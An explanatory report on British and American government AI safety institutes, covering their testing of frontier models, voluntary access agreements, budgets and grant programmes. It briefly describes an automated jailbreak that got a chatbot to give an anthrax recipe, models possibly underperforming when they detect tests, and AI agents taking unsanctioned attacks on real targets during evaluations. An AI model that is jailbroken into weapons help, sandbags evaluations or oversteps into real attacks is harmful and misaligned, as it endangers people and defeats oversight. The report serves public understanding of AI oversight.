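# Government AI safety institutes as a counterweight to AI companies' own safety teams

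## What the institutes are, and the main views of what they can do

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Some also conduct or fund research on making these models safe. Britain and the United States launched the first two in the same week of November 2023, and about ten other governments have followed. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Both focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

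A few companies build those models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each has its own safety staff. Governments set up the institutes so that the public would not depend on those staff alone. Close observers disagree about whether the institutes are strong enough for that.

### Why it matters who holds the models

Safety research on a frontier model requires access to the model, computing power to run experiments on it, and people who understand such systems. The companies are ahead on all three. They have each new model before anyone else, and sometimes they do not release it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The companies also pay far more than a government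 can, though many AISI researchers turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work at the institute.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that new AI computing capacity installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. These figures are broken down by country rather than by chip owner, so they do not measure the companies' share, but they do show how little of the supply a British or Japanese institute could hope to draw on.

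The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said that only a small number of private organisations were evaluating the most advanced AI systems, that most of that work took place inside the leading companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. It also said that the companies' own safety research followed no common standard of quality.

Automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, would make computing power and access to the strongest models more important. While people do the research, an academic with a good idea and a modest budget can still contribute. If AI systems propose the hypotheses, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results, a group's output depends on how many copies of a system its computing power can run and how capable each copy is. The most capable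 model may be one that no outsider can use. Human experts still matter because somebody has to set the problems and judge the answers, and a subtly misaligned system is a poor judge of its own alignment work.

An institute that had to wait for public releases would then be studying older models than the companies were, and using weaker AI systems to do the research. But if companies sold outsiders their best systems on equal terms, a small institute could use them for work it cannot hire enough people to do. So the worry is less about automation itself than about who gets the strongest models, how early they get them, and how much computing time they can pay for. The AI Security Institute already lists the ability of AI systems to conduct AI research among the things it studies.

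### Testing, research and enforcement

An outside body could do three quite different jobs, and arguments about the institutes often run them together.

AISI and CAISI both test AI models. Some tests measure what a model could do for an attacker. AISI found, for example, that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours. Other tests measure how well a model's safeguards hold, usually by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find weaknesses. Four AISI staff demonstrated this for The New York Times. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The team shares such findings with the company,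 which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

A test of this kind can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none. The UK government accepted this at the outset, saying that evaluations might not reveal everything a model could do and that the institute would not declare any system safe.

AISI looks for remedies through safety research on alignment and control, which means overseeing and constraining AI systems even when they are somewhat misaligned. It also gives grants to outside researchers. Ministers wanted it to take up research that academia and industry could not or did not pursue.

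Enforcement means making a company do something it would rather not do, such as hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release. It requires authority given by law. AISI, the British institute, has no such authority over the companies, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements. AISI's 2023 founding paper described it as "not a regulator" and gave it no responsibility for release decisions. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle repeated the point in February 2025, when he assured companies that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

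### How the institutes began, and how they changed

AISI grew out of the UK's Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a wider purpose. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced the taskforce in April 2023. Foundation models are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on huge volumes of data for use across many tasks. The £100 million was intended for infrastructure for these models and for buying them for public services. Ministers wanted national capability and broad adoption as well as safety.

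On 7 September 2023 the government renamed its AI taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its role in evaluating risk, according to the *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) it gave Parliament. The technology investor Ian Hogarth chaired the Taskforce. Its advisers included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In November the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute and kept the research team, while the work on public-sector uses and national capability stayed with the parent department. By then the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was presenting the whole £100 million as funding for AI safety and saying it was more than any other country had provided. That comparison overstates the early safety budget, because not all of the money was originally for safety. The new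 institute's first task was to set up ways to test powerful new models before their launch, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

The United States acted at the same time. Days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced a sister body inside NIST. From the start, the institute's work leaned towards standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and it also included test environments for researchers.

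Both institutes lost the word "safety" from their names in 2025. On 14 February Kyle renamed the British one the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This plainly changed the institute's work on bias, since the founding paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate, though Kyle insisted that the work would not change. The remit still included loss of human control over AI. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, was "deeply concerned".

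The US change went further. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess the AI systems of adversary countries, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. CAISI also became the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. NIST later removed "safety" from the name of the institute's partner consortium too.

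Canada, Japan, Singapore, Australia, France and India have comparable institutes, and The New York Times counts China as well. The European Union's counterpart is the European Commission's AI Office, which, unlike AISI and CAISI, has a law to enforce, the EU's AI Act. In November 2024 ten members formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network works mainly on evaluation methods. Its first guidance document, described in the AI Security Institute's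 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers topics such as how outside evaluators should choose benchmarks and draw out a model's full abilities. Members also bring national aims to the network. NIST (2026), for example, promised that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in its discussions.

### The case that the institutes are a real counterweight

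The best-known argument for the institutes comes from Sunak (2023), *Prime Minister's speech on AI*. Sunak observed that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He argued that the public should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they did not always understand what their models might become capable of and were competing to build the best ones fastest. In his view, only governments could properly assess risks to national security, and only states had the power and legitimacy to keep people safe. He concluded that the state needed its own experts to test the models. He did not call for new laws, because he doubted that anyone could write sensible ones for a technology they did not yet understand.

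The national security premise is the hardest to rebut. Testers need to know which steps in building a weapon are difficult to judge whether a model would really help someone build one, and much of that knowledge is secret. A company can hire biologists and hackers, but it cannot give them clearance to read government intelligence. AISI draws on the defence and intelligence agencies for this knowledge.

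Supporters also point to what Britain has built since. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding and priority use of public supercomputers. In mid-2026 its senior people included former leaders of teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director came from GCHQ. By late November its directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Supporters argue that the institute can match a company's safety team in skill, has secret knowledge that the team lacks, and has no product to sell.

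In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, gave the argument a historical precedent. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state created an inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He used the example to argue that protection depends on expertise, which can start small. The comparison is less favourable to AISI than Narayan suggested, because AISI has the staff the inspectorate lacked but no such laws to enforce.

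### The case for legal powers

The second group of critics starts from that gap. One expert pointed it out right after Sunak's speech in October 2023, complaining in a reaction collected by the Science Media Centre that the prime minister did not trust AI firms to mark their own homework and yet "seems content to continue to allow this to happen anyway".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the House of Commons published on 18 November, is now the fullest argument that voluntary cooperation is not enough. The MPs opened their inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns (the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). They call AISI's work "invaluable" and want the government to protect and strengthen it. But they argue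 that the work depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither early access to new models nor disclosure of incidents, and doesn't settle what happens when the institute and a company reach different conclusions about the same model. They also argue that a government accountable to Parliament should decide how much risk society accepts. The committee therefore wants legislation, and it lists the lack of powers over access and release among the ten gaps it identifies.

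The Ada Lovelace Institute reached a similar conclusion in July. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its view that AISI has world-class technical capacity but no connection to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk but not prevent it. Ada Lovelace wants a dedicated regulator. The campaign group ControlAI would make AISI itself the regulator, which would keep the expertise and the powers in one body but would also change what a company agrees to when it gives AISI's testers access.

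Some people accept the diagnosis but put less weight on the legal remedy. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call AISI "highly effective" but say it depends on the companies' goodwill, which they no longer consider certain. They want the institute to be useful in ways that depend less on early access, such as supporting British firms that evaluate AI and leading research on how to verify and trace the actions of AI agents.

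### The case that the institutes cannot balance the companies

A more pessimistic view is that the institutes would fall short even with better laws, because they are too small, too exposed to politics, or built for the wrong job. The New York Times reported that "many fear" AISI's work is insufficient, but did not name any of them. The individual reasons have named defenders, but it would be unfair to attribute the whole conclusion to any of those people.

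The most obvious constraint on the institutes is their size. The New York Times compared the world's spending on AI safety with the vast sums going into building and selling AI, and noted that researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) receive no information about how companies train their top models. The institutes also recognise that their resources are limited. France's institute has published advice, summarised by AISI, on what evaluators should prioritise when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise. It recommends that they work out which decision a test will inform, then begin with light tests and go deeper only if those find something.

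Being small is a bigger handicap for some of the institutes' jobs than for others. An auditor is usually much smaller than the firm it audits, and a handful of people can break a safeguard that hundreds designed. Size matters more in research, where output grows with resources, and most in automated research, where governments would have to fund enough computing power to keep pace with the companies.

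The worry about politics draws on the events of 2025, when Kyle and Lutnick each changed an institute's name and priorities by announcement. The commentator Paulo Carvao (2025), who called language about AI governance "never neutral", saw the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. Foreign politics matters too. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) reports advice to MPs that Britain cannot rely on continued access to the most advanced AI systems. That advice concerned the whole country, but an institute that tests other countries' models is more exposed to a loss of access than most users are.

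The objection about purpose is that testing finds faults in a model but does not show how to build one that stays aligned. Ministers conceded this in 2023, when they wrote that evaluations alone were "not sufficient" and gave AISI a research function for that reason. The objection therefore applies more to CAISI than to AISI, since Lutnick's list of CAISI's tasks covers standards, evaluations and coordination with other agencies but does not mention alignment. AISI's research role is debatable too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that AISI would overstretch its technical staff if it became a research funder. But anyone who fears that alignment research will end up entirely inside the companies has reason to want more public funding of it.

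Most of this disagreement is about access, resources and independence. Optimists expect the institutes to keep seeing new models before release, while critics doubt that this access will last once a company or government no longer wants it to. The two sides also disagree about whether public money can pay for a substantial share of safety research or only for competent testing, and whether an institute that needs companies' goodwill and ministers' approval can publish a finding that neither group welcomes and push for action on it.

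## Access to unreleased models: what the agreements give and who can withdraw it

Outside testers see a frontier model before its release only if the developer agrees. In Britain and the United States, developers give this access under voluntary agreements.

### What happens in a pre-deployment test

The company decides when a model is ready and which version the testers get. Developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public version would refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testers would learn how well it refuses but little about what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Testers can measure that ability in a model with weaker or no safeguards, and red-team the safeguards separately.

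NIST did not announce a minimum length for a test. In June 2026 a presidential executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days is the maximum, and a company with a rival about to launch has a strong incentive to offer much less. When the American and British institutes jointly tested new models in late 2024, they warned that their findings were preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

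In the United States, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests, some of which can run in classified environments. They give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. The company also receives the findings, but NIST described the resulting changes as "voluntary product improvements", and the company does not have to fix a fault, delay a launch or warn its customers. Companies still fix many faults because they want to learn about broken safeguards before criminals exploit them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. The arrangement probably works worst for faults that would take months to repair, because the company's interest then conflicts with the tester's advice.

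The companies also withhold a lot, including all training information, so AISI's researchers study a model's behaviour without knowing what produced it. If a model fails at a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or it may have learned to underperform when a situation looks like a test. Training records could help distinguish these explanations. They matter even more for alignment research, which largely studies how training shapes a model's goals.

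A dispute in December 2026 concerned similar secrecy. Anthropic had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine internal data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Anthropic redacted parts of the report, and the Commons business committee asked to see the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair replied the same day in a letter with the same title (Byrne, 2026), which pointed out that a reason not to publish material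 does not justify refusing to share it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

### How the agreements developed

The American agreements began in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The institute would get access to major new models before and after public release, and would suggest safety improvements in return.

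The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to a spokesperson cited in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. NIST said the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The partnerships are now also meant to inform the government about international AI competition.

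CAISI also announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that remained unreleased. The agreements cover assessments both before and after release, and CAISI did not break down the total, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the evaluations took place before release. The total also does not show how thorough the tests were.

Britain's arrangements date from Rishi Sunak's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where developers agreed to submit new models to AISI. In May 2024 the Commons science and technology committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI had been unable to get some companies' models before release, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, Wired-Gov reported. Without a law requiring access, the government's only sanction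 is publicity, which works only on companies that mind being named.

Access then improved. In a Commons debate in May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the government praised AISI as one of the few labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. Ministers have an interest in saying so, but later reporting supports the claim at least for Anthropic.

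In December 2025 Google DeepMind went beyond testing and signed a research agreement with AISI, under which it shares proprietary models, data and ideas, and the two publish work together. They are studying, among other things, how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may give early warning of harmful behavior. The agreement brings government researchers closer to the access a company's own safety staff have than a pre-release test does, although Google DeepMind still chooses what to share.

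### What early access produced: the Mythos test

AISI's test of Mythos, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public, is the clearest example of the value of access. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its own results six days later.

The institute built the test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The steps run from scouting the network to controlling all of it, so a model has to carry out a long plan, whereas many older cyber tests posed one puzzle at a time. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

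AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. The test is therefore good evidence that Mythos could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had a foothold, but much weaker evidence that it could take over a well-guarded one.

Without AISI, the public would have had only Anthropic's word for the abilities of a model that almost nobody could try. A company that announces its product is too dangerous to sell is also advertising it, so a measurement by AISI, which had no product to sell, was useful to banks, hospitals and other governments deciding how worried to be. Anthropic had already decided by itself whether to release the model, so the test did not settle that question.

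### How access failed in September 2026

Five months later AISI lost early access to Anthropic's models. On 9 September Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico revealed that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them.

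The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The stated aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners. A senior US official also gave Politico a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

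It is unclear whether Anthropic turned AISI away of its own accord before the White House stepped in. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, wrote that the company had "declined" to submit its latest model, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as its second refusal within a month. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the missed test of Mythos 5.1, but that does not establish whose decision it was. Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to widen access to international partners. The official who spoke to Politico described American review first as the policy for "every new frontier model". Both statements suggest that Anthropic was already following Washington's wishes in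 early September, though neither proves it. It is also unclear whether OpenAI complied with the request, because the company declined to comment.

The US reversed course on 11 October. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper stories. Counted from the first report about Mythos 5.1, it lasted at least 32 days, long enough to cover several important launches.

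If a model is on general sale, a gap of this kind means AISI loses its early access and the version without safeguards, but it can still use the public version like any other customer. If only American organisations may use the model, AISI loses all access to it. The October decision removed an objection from Washington, but it did not change the agreements or give AISI a right to the next model.

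The United States has shown that it can compel AI companies as well as make requests of them. According to Lawfare's analysis, on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technologies may go abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Stan noted that Bloomberg described the measure as a block on releasing the models to any foreign national. On its face, that description covers most of AISI's staff. The American system amounts to licensing in practice, according to the same Lawfare analysis.

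The order changes how CAISI's voluntary agreements should be read, because a company negotiating with CAISI knows that another part of the same department can stop its exports overnight. That gives the company good reason to cooperate. AISI has no such authority behind it. Worse for the British, the US government can use the same power to block AISI's access to models.

### Whether a law could compel access

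The obvious remedy is to give an institute statutory power to demand a model. *Guardrails for growth*, a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, puts the lack of such a power second among its ten gaps and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims third. The committee was right to separate the two, because a government could obtain a model and still be unable to check what the company says about it, for example if the evidence lies in training records. The committee also lists weak controls on the use of models inside companies before release, and the lack of power to halt deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a complaint similar to this last one in July, when it said that even guaranteed access would leave AISI writing reports that a company could ignore.

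Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has also pressed for a law. In September it called for an oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the entire AI supply chain, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment. The government had not introduced a bill by October 2026, according to Rough's House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it powers to make regulations on AI safety, intended mainly for illegal AI-generated content, but it had not used them.

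Ministers now defend the voluntary system openly. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He mainly argued that the United States and China dominate frontier development, so Britain could lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone (reported most fully in Business Quarter, 2026, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*). A week earlier, Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the labs (transcribed in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The government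 wants independent checks as an international principle but declines to require them at home.

A better argument for the voluntary system than the one Reynolds made is that willing companies may give testers more than they would under a legal requirement. They have provided models without safeguards, models they never released, and engineers' time to explain them. A company forced by law to hand over a model may supply only what the law specifies, as late as the law allows. But this argument assumes that the company is free to share more than it must, and in September it apparently was not.

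The committee concedes that firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, is the large exception. Parliament could still regulate what the other firms sell in Britain, by barring any company from offering a frontier model there until AISI has tested it. Britain already regulates foreign internet companies this way. The Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services with British users wherever the provider is based.

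Had such a rule existed in September, it would have applied to Opus 5.5, which was a commercial launch. The White House had only made a request, so a legal duty to AISI would have given Anthropic a respectable reason to refuse, or at least to delay the British launch. The rule would not have covered Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations and there was no British sale to attach a condition to. If Washington had used export controls, as it did in June, Anthropic would have faced two contradictory laws and would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. A British statute could therefore protect AISI against a reluctant company, and perhaps against informal pressure from the White House, but not against a formal American order. Reynolds's warning also has some force here, because a company might skip a market of Britain's size.

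The European Union has a bigger market and has already legislated. Under the AI Act, its AI Office can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers date from August 2026 and apply to any company that puts a model on the European market.

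The AI Office's powers mostly apply after launch, because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. When companies cooperate, AISI gets access to models earlier than the AI Office can require by law. Unlike AISI, however, the AI Office can punish a company for refusing access.

The Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill of 2024 that never became law, would have given what is now CAISI a permanent basis in statute but left its testing voluntary. Such a statute would be worth having because it would make an institute harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or redirect, but it would not oblige any company to hand over a model.

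The remaining option is an agreement between governments. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. Burnham hopes to use the presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China for this. The American signature matters most for AISI's access, and it would have to commit the White House as well as the companies, because the White House asked the companies to keep their models from British testers.

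## Money, staff, computing power and grants for outside researchers

An institute with early access to a model still needs people to study it and computers to run the experiments. AISI is well resourced for a government body, and CAISI is much less so. Comparing either with a company's safety team is harder because companies publish little about what those teams cost.

### Budgets

AISI receives £66 million a year through its parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2026) allocated AISI £240 million of its research budget for the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, or £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million, according to Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Reuters gave no period for this money. Spread over the same four years, it would give AISI an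 extra £30 million a year, nearly half its current annual funding.

In May The New York Times had reported that AISI had £360 million of government money, while CAISI would receive about $10 million that year. The comparison exaggerates the gap because the British figure must cover several years, though the newspaper did not say how many. At £66 million a year, £360 million would last about five and a half years. It is also close to the sum of the £240 million and the £100 million that ministers gave the original taskforce in 2023, so it probably covers everything promised between 2023 and 2030. It cannot include the £120 million that came in October. AISI's annual £66 million is worth about $88 million, which is nearly nine times CAISI's budget, whereas the reported figures imply a ratio of 48.

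Congress may give CAISI more money. In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Congress would still have to approve the money each year. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, which would have put CAISI slightly above AISI's current funding, but he withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire.

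Reuters noted that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, over 130 times AISI's annual funding. But that total includes training models, running them for customers and selling them. No leading company publishes a budget or headcount for safety research, and any such figure would depend on what counts as safety research. For example, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making a product that businesses will buy. Still, if Anthropic spent only 1% of its total on safety research, that would be more than AISI's entire annual funding.

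### Staff and pay

DSIT had one AI researcher when Ian Hogarth arrived to lead the taskforce in June 2023. About a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AI Security Institute, 2024), and by 2026 it had over 100 technical staff. The New York Times put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which is probably too low because AISI's count of over 100 excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams.

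AISI has grown this fast on civil service pay. Apart from senior leaders, its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. A $2 million package at a company would be about ten times that. According to the AISI job advertisement *Software Engineer*, the institute reaches its ceiling by adding a technical allowance to a base salary, and most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. It also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension.

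Some good researchers turn such packages down to work for a government, so the pay gap does not keep all of them away. But some of them describe the job as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. An institute that loses experienced researchers every few years has to keep rebuilding its knowledge of how to test models, and a pay gap of this size makes each replacement harder to find.

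### Computing power

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of national computing, which it shares with other researchers. This consists of the AI Research Resource (a group of public supercomputers for AI research) and a planned exascale machine. One of the Resource's computers, Isambard-AI, opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025, and DSIT has committed £1 billion to increasing the Resource's capacity 20-fold. AISI does not publish its own share in chips or hours, so nobody can compare it with what a company's safety team uses.

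Company figures are no more informative. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superhuman AI. It did not say how much that was, and it dissolved the team in May 2024.

Public supercomputers can run a model only if the AI Security Institute (AISI) has its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and companies normally keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. More chips would not remove this limit. Researchers who want to retrain a model or examine its internal workings therefore tend to use open-weight models, which anyone can download. On cyber tasks, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The comparison covers only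 released models, however, and companies' own staff may already be working with the next one.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new British biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models, Reuters reported. That is about three times AISI's annual funding. The credits presumably cost the companies much less than their face value, which is one reason they can offer computing that a public body would struggle to buy.

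### Research inside AISI

AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by 2026, according to DSIT. Its research teams also study questions that apply across models. Their study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, found that the systems can shift political opinions. The teams are also studying whether models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

Some of this work explains bad behaviour rather than measuring it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (hiding malicious code in software other people install). Such an analysis can identify the circumstances in which a model misbehaves, but it is less likely to find the cause in the model's training, because companies do not share training records with the institute.

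AISI has its own alignment and control researchers, but it also funds outsiders to look for remedies. Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that AISI's own staff study abilities that could help an AI system evade human control, and how prone models are to misaligned actions, while grant-holders do more of the foundational work on building systems that pursue the goals people give them. If that description is right, much of the public effort to find remedies depends on the grants. AISI's total of 100 technical staff does not show how many work on alignment.

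Problems in testing can also take up the institute's staff time. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, put several teams to work on security, and was ready to resume most testing around 1 October.

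### The two smaller grant programmes

AISI's first grant scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, funded research on society's ability to cope as financial markets, hospitals and energy grids come to rely on AI. Many banks might, for instance, use the same model and make the same mistake at once. An AI company has little reason to investigate this, since the danger comes from how its customers behave together. The institute announced the scheme at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 and chose 20 projects to receive up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total. The projects were still under way in 2025.

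The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with £5 million for research on security topics such as cyberattacks, misuse and the protection of safeguards. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, enough for 25 to 100 projects. Universities and non-profit organisations from any country could apply, but had to propose research that would not happen without the money.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) designed the fund to move quickly. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which AISI promised to review within two to four weeks. Each shortlisted group then worked with an AISI staff member on a full application, usually for two weeks, and got a decision within another four. That is about ten weeks at most, which is fast for public research money. But AISI paid monthly in arrears, once a group had reported on its milestones, and would consider a single advance payment only in exceptional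 cases. A small non-profit, unlike a university, may not be able to cover the cost of a researcher until the money arrives.

### The Alignment Project

The largest of the three programmes, and the only one devoted to alignment, is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, charities and companies. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of that, about 21%. The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian and Australian institutes and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. Company money made the fund larger, but it also raises the question of whether it compromises the institute's independence.

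AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It judged each on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and whether anyone could act on the results. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects in eight countries won funding. That was about 7.5% of all applications but 59% of the shortlist, so most applications were rejected at the first stage. Grants averaged about £450,000 and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

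AISI described three of the projects to show the range:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on AISI's advisory board.
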